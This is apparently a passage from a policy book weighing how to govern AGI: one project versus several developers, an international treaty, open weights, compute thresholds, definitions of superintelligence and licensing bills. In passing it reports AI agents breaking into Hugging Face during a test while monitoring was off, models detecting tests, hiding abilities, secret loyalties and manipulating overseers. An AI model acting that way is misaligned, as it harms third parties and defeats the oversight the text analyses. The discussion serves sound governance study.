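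A single all-powerful AGI project could be wrong even if its leaders stayed kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being at the mercy of another person's will, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. By that standard, everyone outside the project would lose their freedom, however well it treated them. A few competing projects would only partly solve this problem, because the public would have somebody else to turn to, but the projects would still hold a lot of power between them and might collude.

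### Whether one project would make better decisions

A merger would probably make AI research slower and more bureaucratic. American fusion research may be an example. In the 1960s scientists were trying many designs, but much of the funding later went to large ring-shaped reactors called tokamaks, and progress slowed. Concentrating the funding may have kept scientists from finding a better design. But progress may have slowed because fusion required better magnets and materials, in which case centralisation was not the cause.

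The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs quickly, but it is less relevant to a single AGI project than it seems. It mostly started from scratch, with hardly any existing bomb programme to build on, whereas a single AGI project today would have to combine large companies that already compete.

Bureaucracy that slows a project also delays its safety research, and it is unlikely to slow the work when slowing down matters most. A slower project may therefore help less than people who think alignment needs more time might hope.

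A single project also depends heavily on who runs it. If a president appointed someone who didn't take the dangers seriously, no other Western developer could set a better example. With several developers, one company's bad judgement affects only part of the industry. This is a large advantage if mistakes are recoverable. But if one mistake could be catastrophic, each additional developer adds another chance of making it, and a single careful project may be safer.

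### The tentative verdict against centralisation

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure. They think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several, so they would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. If AI is likely to take over, it matters less which humans would have abused it, and the care taken by the first project to reach AGI matters more than the number of projects. Hadshar and Davidson could answer that a merger would do little to prevent a takeover, because it might intensify the race with China and regulators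 could restrain several Western developers. The main disagreement is probably over whether regulation would work, since someone who expects it to fail has a much better reason to want one project.

They also argue that centralisation is not inevitable. Training is becoming more expensive, which favours fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, the market could support at least two. The government will certainly want influence over AGI, but it can get that through contracts and regulation without merging the projects.

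### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top of its 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive domains. It emphasised partnerships between the government and companies but gave no specific plan for funding them, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

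The commission wanted speed, which is a poor starting point for a project that may need to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. She does not say whether the United States should centralise AGI, but proposes seven features that would make a government project safer:

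- Staff would report dangerous capabilities through an emergency channel and have a protected way to dissent.
- Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject major steps.
- Internal auditors would check the project's safety work, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe.
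- A division outside the development teams would follow foreign progress and plan for crises, including theft of the model and a coup from within.
- Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- A plan for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could speed up the work.

The power to stop is the most carefully designed of these. A halt would go through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it wider permissions, the technical teams would have to present a structured, evidence-based argument that the step was safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority. The limit on automated research is useful too, because if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need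 30 times as many hours to supervise it.

A single project could follow these rules more easily than a private company, since no domestic competitor would profit from a pause. But Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI until the science improved. She thinks the project should accept the delay, but a government that had built the project to win a race probably would not.

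Hastings-Woodhouse puts the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal. This gap matters because she suggests modelling the board on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. Such a board might prevent many accidents, but it would not necessarily stop a president with a loyal Senate from using a safe AGI for personal ends.

### An international project

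Sharing control among several governments would address that problem more directly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends a project led by democratic governments, on the assumption that the first AGI project might end up ruling the world. Democratic governments have long experience of holding political power, which company boards were never designed to do. If one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

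Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to the whole world, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up as much control as a global project would require. Another reason is public support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. That may be true of the range of opinions, but it does not give the coalition any right to rule the billions of people it leaves out.

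Forethought would give each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much influence as an American. The arrangement would be temporary, so that members could design a permanent one later with AGI's help. Forethought is describing only what would be better if the first project became a world government, and does not claim that these recommendations are best all things considered.

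Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns these ideas into a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, several of which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need permission to train models using more than 10^27 operations outside it. The arrangement would end five years after AGI arrived or in 2045, whichever came first.

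The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would include deploying a model, publishing its weights and setting limits on whose interests the AI serves. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes between them, so the United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, just over the threshold. Starting a new training run is not listed as a major decision, but members would have to agree by supermajority on a safety policy governing development.

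There would also be physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests an alternative in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Dividing the model would be a weaker protection than it sounds, because somebody has to combine the parts to run it, and half the computing power would be in the United States.

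The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival project, as European countries created Airbus to have an alternative to American aircraft. Such threats seem unlikely now, but might become believable if governments thought AGI was about to make them powerless.

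The proposal's author calls it tentatively desirable but has become more hesitant, partly because a purely software-driven intelligence explosion now seems likely to be more muted, and partly because commercial incentives may solve alignment. METR's later findings at Anthropic give some reason to doubt that such an explosion would be more muted, and the break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that commercial incentives will solve alignment.

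### Open weights as a check on power

Supporters of open weights want to prevent anyone from controlling AGI alone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off a critic's access, raise the price or secretly change the copies other people run. Outside researchers can also search the model's internals for hidden loyalties. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

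The commission that had called for a Manhattan Project reported in 2026 that open models were keeping China near the frontier despite American restrictions on chips. Businesses also like open models for practical reasons. Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* reports that, by some estimates, about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese ones. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said that Chinese open models were cheaper and easy to customise, and that using them to train industrial models had no disadvantages.

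In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives took a much darker view in a joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026; House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They regard China's open models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and compare them with the cheap Huawei equipment that American networks later had to remove at great cost. They also warn that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The committees found much of the use of these models hard to track, so the 80% figure is probably only a rough guess.

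Yet the committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, because American companies offer nothing competitive at a similar price. The committees object mainly to depending on China rather than to open weights. A company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it without Beijing's permission, but it may come to rely on China for newer versions.

The more fundamental objection is that open weights give dangerous capabilities to everyone. A user can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if somebody finds a new danger. Hastings-Woodhouse made this point in 2025 about stolen weights, and it also applies to published ones. Among other capabilities, she would test whether a model can guide an amateur through designing and using a biological weapon. With a closed model, the developer can at least block such requests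 and ban the user.

Open models help defenders as well. In cybersecurity, a company can use the same model as its attackers to find its own weaknesses, then fix them. But there may be no quick fix for a new disease, so the argument for openness is much weaker in biology. A reasonable policy would be to assess what each model can do and publish those whose worst uses society can defend against.

Open weights could also make the race more dangerous. They let followers start close behind the leader, and in the race model a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. If the danger became obvious, nobody could order thousands of independent users to stop.

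Open weights also might not prevent one developer from dominating. An AGI needs chips to run, so a company with huge data centres could run far more copies of a published model than a university could. The best open models already trail the leading closed ones by months, which could matter enormously in an intelligence explosion. Publication is also usually voluntary, and a developer that wanted power would stop publishing just when its models became decisive. Even Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Open weights are therefore a useful check on companies that sell ordinary AI services, but they can't be relied on to constrain the first developer to build AGI.

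### Choosing an arrangement that can change

For now, a few well-supervised developers seem better than a single project or the publication of every frontier model. They can expose each other's misconduct, and a government can still order all of them to stop. This depends on strong supervision, because without it the developers could race as recklessly as the teams in the model.

This arrangement is also the easiest to reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, and a project that had become more powerful than its government would not let the government break it up. Several developers can still merge if alignment turns out to be harder than expected. If one of them pulls too far ahead, the government could make it share its technology. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best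 model.

A merger would have to happen before an intelligence explosion made it impossible, so even people who hope a single project will never be needed have reason to work out now how it should share power.

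## Which systems and companies a law on AGI would cover

A government that wants to supervise AGI developers has to define in law which ones it means. People disagree about whether AGI already exists, so the law can't just cover "anyone building AGI". Legislators have instead defined developers by how much computation they use to train a model, how much they earn, or what the model can do.

Most laws and bills on frontier models start with a threshold for training compute, because a developer can calculate it in advance and must do so to buy or rent the chips. Compute is a cruder measure than capability, which ultimately matters more. But a developer can test capability only once the model exists, and by then the company may already be using a dangerous model internally.

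### How to count training computation

There is a rule of thumb for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change.

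Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Those figures are close to those for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta published in July 2024.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations used in training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses the same figure, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26, as does S. 2938, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives,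 also use 10^26.

| Law or bill | Status | Training computation | Covers the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Before Congress | At least 10^25 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Before Congress | More than 10^26 | No |
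| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Before Congress | More than 10^26 | No |
| Utah's HB 286 | Died in the state Senate | More than 10^26 | No |

To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The lower threshold covers some fairly old technology. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But it would stop a company from training a new model on the scale of GPT-4. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, so a hospital adapting its own copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model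 might have to stop.

### Why compute thresholds age

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. In a little over two years, 10^25 would be enough, and an equally dangerous model would then fall outside every threshold in the table.

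Some capable models already do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming.

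The rule of thumb also leaves out the computation that a model uses in its many attempts at each task during reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the threshold. S. 2938 says only that the developer "trained" the system with more than 10^26 operations, so a company near the threshold might argue that these later stages don't count.

None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies together. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different software set-up and no further training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were more dangerous together than any one would have been alone, but a threshold for each model does not take into account how many copies are running.

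A developer can also stay below a computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The recitals of the EU AI Act count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that may be a small fraction of what it took to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly, covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

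Thresholds can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including some that are years behind the leaders and no more dangerous than developers were before the law existed.

### Who may change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the EU's computation threshold by itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A model above the threshold is presumed to be covered by the rules, but its developer can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a smaller model because of its capabilities or how many people use it.

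Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the secretary of the new AI department would adjust the threshold every year. That is fast enough to keep up with the technology, but a secretary normally answers to the president. Unless the bill limits the adjustment, a president who disliked the law could have the threshold raised until the law covered nobody.

S. 2938 has the opposite weakness, because its definition would be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new one, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is nearly as hard as passing a new law. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

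The EU's arrangement seems the best of these, because a regulator that can name individual models doesn't need a threshold that is right for every model.

### What a revenue line misses

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and HB 286 would have done much the same. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) was a discussion draft by the two representatives who also wrote the FRONTIER Act. Under it, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one.

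These thresholds spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance. They also include the revenue of affiliates, so a rich company can't avoid the law by putting its AI research in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company can pay for its research with investors' money, which isn't revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could build AGI without meeting the draft's definition of a frontier developer.

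The draft would probably not cover a government project either. Such a project has no revenue in the ordinary sense, and the draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If the government took over the leading developer, the draft would do little to restrain it.

S. 2938 applies to anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" a system above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue, so a start-up that adapted a very large open-weight model could have the same duties as OpenAI. Neglecting those duties would cost it at least $1 million a day. It would be sensible to exempt companies with little revenue that only modify someone else's model, but it is hard to see why a company training a frontier model from scratch should be exempt because it hasn't sold anything yet.

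### Two legal definitions of superintelligence

S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill both define artificial superintelligence by capability. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill describe their definition differently in a one-page summary than in their press release of 23 September.

| | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar, one-page summary | Sanders-Casar, press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans | "match or exceed" | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
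| How widely | "most domains or tasks" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Other traits it must have | Can work autonomously for long periods, and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control | None | None |
| Another way to qualify | None | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Includes systems that are easy to modify to meet the definition | Yes | Yes, for the comparison with humans | Not mentioned |

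The summary is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, undated), and the press release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its publication, also reported "exceeds", in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and The Standard says "surpasses". Both reports support the press release's wording. But a court would apply the bill's exact wording, and all of these sources are paraphrases that differ on details such as how many fields the system must excel in, so they don't establish whether S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 cover a system that only matches humans.

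Whether a ban on superintelligence covers systems that "match" humans or only those that "exceed" them matters because AGI need only match skilled people. The first wording would ban AGI as well, while the second would let a company build AGI but nothing more capable. Even the second wording is unclear, because an AGI no cleverer than a good engineer might still do a year's engineering in a week. The bill would need to specify whether speed counts as exceeding humans.

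Both definitions also leave open which humans a system should be compared with. A system might outperform the average adult at most cognitive tasks long before it outperforms a specialist at each one. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities had become unacceptable. That would be hard to decide for a system that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at managing people.

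In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute can define its own terms, so the new wording needn't change what a ban covers, but the public may well misunderstand what Congress is proposing to ban.

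### Whether released systems already qualify

S. 2938 requires all three of its traits. The best released models arguably have the first, since they can work alone on software for many hours. Whether they have the second depends on which humans they are compared with. Ethan Mollick thought Claude Fable 5.2 was close to the level of most human experts, so it might well pass if compared with an ordinary adult. The third is the potential for a system to modify itself in ways that could "plausibly" escape human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity. Released models can write training code, but nobody has shown one independently improving itself beyond its developer's control.

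A strict reading therefore excludes current systems, though an official could cite words like "potentially" and "plausibly" to argue otherwise. Including today's systems would have limited consequences, because S. 2938 doesn't ban superintelligence and uses the term mainly to direct government studies, including one of whether to nationalise the technology.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same judgement could make a company's work illegal. No released system clearly exceeds skilled humans in most fields, and there is no good evidence that any could destroy or disempower humanity. The one-page summary's wording would be much riskier for developers, because "a broad range" of tasks may mean less than most tasks, and current models already match people at a great many.

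The bill is more likely to reach existing systems through another ban, reported by Roll Call, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors do say in their release that AI models can get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

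This objection is strong if the bill defines its terms loosely. Almost any chatbot can deceive a human, for example by bluffing in a card game. S. 2938 uses a narrower term, "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for instance by hiding its abilities. The Sanders-Casar bill could use the same definition. Its sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair a released model instead of destroying it.

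### Models that never leave the company

AGI may first appear as a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The EU AI Act covers this case poorly, because its duties apply to models on the European market and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. A developer that kept AGI to itself could probably stay outside the Act until it sold something built on the model.

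California's SB 53 applies once a developer has begun to train a frontier model. The largest developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of these assessments.

S. 2938 also applies as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run. The energy secretary could then demand the model's code, training data and weights, even if the developer never released the model. The bill would ban a developer that didn't cooperate from releasing a system outside the company, but not from using an AGI internally.

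Obernolte and Trahan's draft likewise covers developers that have begun training. Its critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, released or not, so they would probably include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The draft does much less about a chief executive who misuses an obedient AGI. Its catastrophic risks involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. A closely supervised model that helped its owner take over a country without such weapons might do none of these things.

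The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to covering that case. Its definition includes any AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government", whoever gives the orders. It bans developing or deploying such a system, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that nobody could acquire or distribute one.

Officials would still have to find out that a secret model existed. A developer can hide a model more easily than the chips that trained it, which is why S. 2938 requires the energy secretary to draw up proposals for continuously monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. Without such monitoring, a government would usually rely on the developer or a whistleblower to learn that a model had crossed the threshold.

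## Licensing: permission before training or release

A licensing law would require the developers covered by its thresholds and definitions to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Supporters of licensing want AGI to be regulated like drugs, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own cars and face recalls and lawsuits if something goes wrong.

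### What the permission would cover

A licence for a company is like a bank's charter. The regulator checks the company's security, testing and management, then lets it build models without separate permission for each one. A licence for a training run covers a single model that does not exist yet, so the regulator has only the developer's plans and predictions of what the model will be able to do. A licence for a release comes after training, when the regulator can test the finished model.

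*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also separates publishing a model's weights from selling access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Since nobody can recall published weights, a sensible law might set a higher standard for publishing them.

Governments could also license auditors, as American states license accountants. Auditors would need a licence to examine AI developers, but developers would not need one to build or sell their systems. Licensing might keep out firms that are incompetent or have conflicts of interest. It would not let anyone block a model's release unless the law also required a favourable audit first.

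### The licence Altman asked for

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman what rules he would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would carry out audits.

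Altman told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that the models of 2023 did not need such a scheme. He wanted it in place as models approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI reached AGI with Astra a little over three years later, the scheme Altman asked for should already be in place.

Senator Lindsey Graham's model at the hearing was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must license a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it. Gary Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under his approach, a developer would have to make a safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that its system was safe enough, and outside scientists would check it. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Hirono doubted this would work, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election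 fraud. Rules about uses would also do little to restrain a developer that kept AGI for its own research.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defended licensing more cautiously. They thought it was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They said licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. But they also argued that requiring a licence only for release might not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

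In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023). An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Companies would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents, and the body could audit them. The licence is mostly for the company, because the conditions concern its practices and no individual model has to pass a test. The framework left the details to a later bill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that lawmakers would have to define key elements of the technology before they could properly license the firms developing it.

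### Where the comparisons with drugs and reactors fail

The FDA's approach to new drugs resembles licensing both a training run and a release. A company has to notify the agency before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. To get approval, the company then has to show that the drug works for a particular disease, usually by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. An AGI would have no particular use to test. It might also harm people who had never used it, and a customer might retrain it after approval.

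Marcus suggested that AI developers release a model to a million people before releasing it to 100 million, much as drug trials start with a few patients and add more. This would catch many ordinary faults, but it would help much less against a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage, or against one dangerous user among the first million.

Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown at a nuclear plant from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AGI will escape control. A reactor also takes years to build and stays in one place, so inspectors know where to find it, whereas a thief could copy a model in hours.

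A licensing system can also become close to a ban without any legislature voting for one. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand were partly responsible, so this doesn't prove that the regulator was too strict.

### How S. 5616 would have reviewed a model

In December 2024 the Republican senator Mitt Romney introduced a more precise scheme with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

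A developer that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would itself have tested the model, using an evaluation the office had designed, and sent in the results with a written notice. The office could then have opened a review and demanded more material.

The evaluation would measure how much the model increased the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. Officials would measure the increase against a baseline of what a person could do without access to any model covered by the bill. This definition would stop a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one from a competitor. But models below the threshold would count towards the baseline, so as they improved, the baseline would rise and a more dangerous model might pass.

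The office would have 90 days to decide whether the developer had done enough about these risks. If not, the head of the office could prohibit the release and would have to explain why. The developer could then submit new evidence for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary, and each process could take up to 90 days. A developer that tried both in turn might wait about 280 days for a final decision. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

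Strictly speaking, this was a veto rather than a licence, because the office did not have to review every model and a developer needed no formal approval if the office did nothing. The bill did not state that the developer had to wait for a review to finish, though the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation. It also gave the office no express power to withdraw a model after release.

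The bill also let a developer keep using a prohibited model inside the company. If an intelligence explosion sped research up tenfold, 280 days would allow more than seven years of ordinary progress. The public would have no access to the model during that time, while the developer's leaders could use it to build something far more powerful. S. 5616 might have been a good defence against terrorists, but it would have done little to restrain the first builder of AGI. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

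### S. 2938 and its missing pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Testers would have to be as good as sophisticated attackers at getting around a model's safeguards. Where feasible, independent assessors would test some models without knowing which ones they were. The department would report the risks to the developer and recommend ways to contain them.

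A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would be liable for a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is probably too low to hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as enough to do so. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. The bill sets no maximum, however, so a court could impose a larger fine.

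| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The developer, with the government's evaluation | The Energy Department's programme |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | Also loss of control, scheming, and damage to civil liberties, competition or jobs |
| Power to prohibit release because of a bad result | Yes | No |
| Time limit for the review | 90 days | None |
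| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |

Under the text of S. 2938 in AGORA, a developer may release its model without approval as long as it takes part in the programme and hands over what the energy secretary requests, even if tests have shown that the model is extremely dangerous. Reason, however, described the bill as requiring approval before deployment. Its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

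Ball still has a point about how the bill might work, because the secretary can keep asking for material and there is no deadline for finishing the tests. An official who wanted to block a release could insist that the developer had not yet handed over everything. The government could use this to delay a safe model from a company it disliked. The bill also gives officials no clear power to stop a dangerous model if its developer cooperates. A time limit on testing and a standard for refusing a release would fix both problems.

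The bill's most controversial clause requires the programme to develop options for dealing with superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would receive the options and have to decide what to do; the clause would not itself authorise the government to seize a company. Planning ahead is reasonable because a government might otherwise make the decision in a panic, but the bill does not require the plan to cover how anyone would restrain the government afterwards.

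Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is therefore better understood as a way to gather evidence for a licensing law than as one itself.

### Why permission might have to come first

At the 2023 hearing, Hawley suggested letting people sue as an alternative to creating a new agency. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that companies would behave better if they feared an enormous judgment, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim.

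Fear of lawsuits probably restrains a company that expects to survive the damage and pay for it. But an engineered pandemic could cost far more than any developer is worth, and compensation would not bring back the dead. A chief executive who used AGI to take over the government would also control the courts. Liability therefore works worst for the harms that make AGI unusual. Licensing would not restrain someone who had already taken power either, but it could force developers to accept checks while the state was still stronger than they were.

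Some of these harms could also happen before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a secret loyalty could enter a model long before customers used it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual way to regulate this stage. Developers would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a safety case before each run, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and testing plans. In time they might need permission, as they already do for a rocket launch or some dangerous biological experiments.

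A frontier training run takes a lot of money and planning, so preparing a safety case would add fairly little to the cost. This argument for licensing each run gets weaker as AI takes over research. Thousands of agents might improve a model through small experiments, and no regulator could approve each one. Licensing the company would then be more useful, because the licence could limit how much research the agents do without supervision and require people to check their work.

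Anderljung and colleagues' first condition for licensing is evidence of possible large-scale harm. That condition now seems nearly met, because OpenAI itself classed Astra as critical for cyberattack. It is harder to judge whether other rules are inadequate, since the main disclosure laws are new.

### Whether anyone can test for safety

Altman's proposal assumed that experts could write tests to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected at the time that his plan was not ready. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) developed this objection more fully in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each fail to achieve what their supporters wanted. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, explains that licensing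 would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up.

Testing has probably become harder since then, because models may now detect when they are being tested. Even a reliable test can miss threats it wasn't designed to detect. S. 5616 barred the office from requiring its evaluation to cover anything beyond the five listed threats, so a model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive could have passed.

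Supporters can answer that a regulator can base a licence on the developer's practices instead of a test of the model. It can check whether the developer protects its weights, whether its monitors cover all its agents and whether outside evaluators have seen its internal versions. These checks would not prove that an AGI was safe, but an inspector could have found, without any theory of alignment, that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

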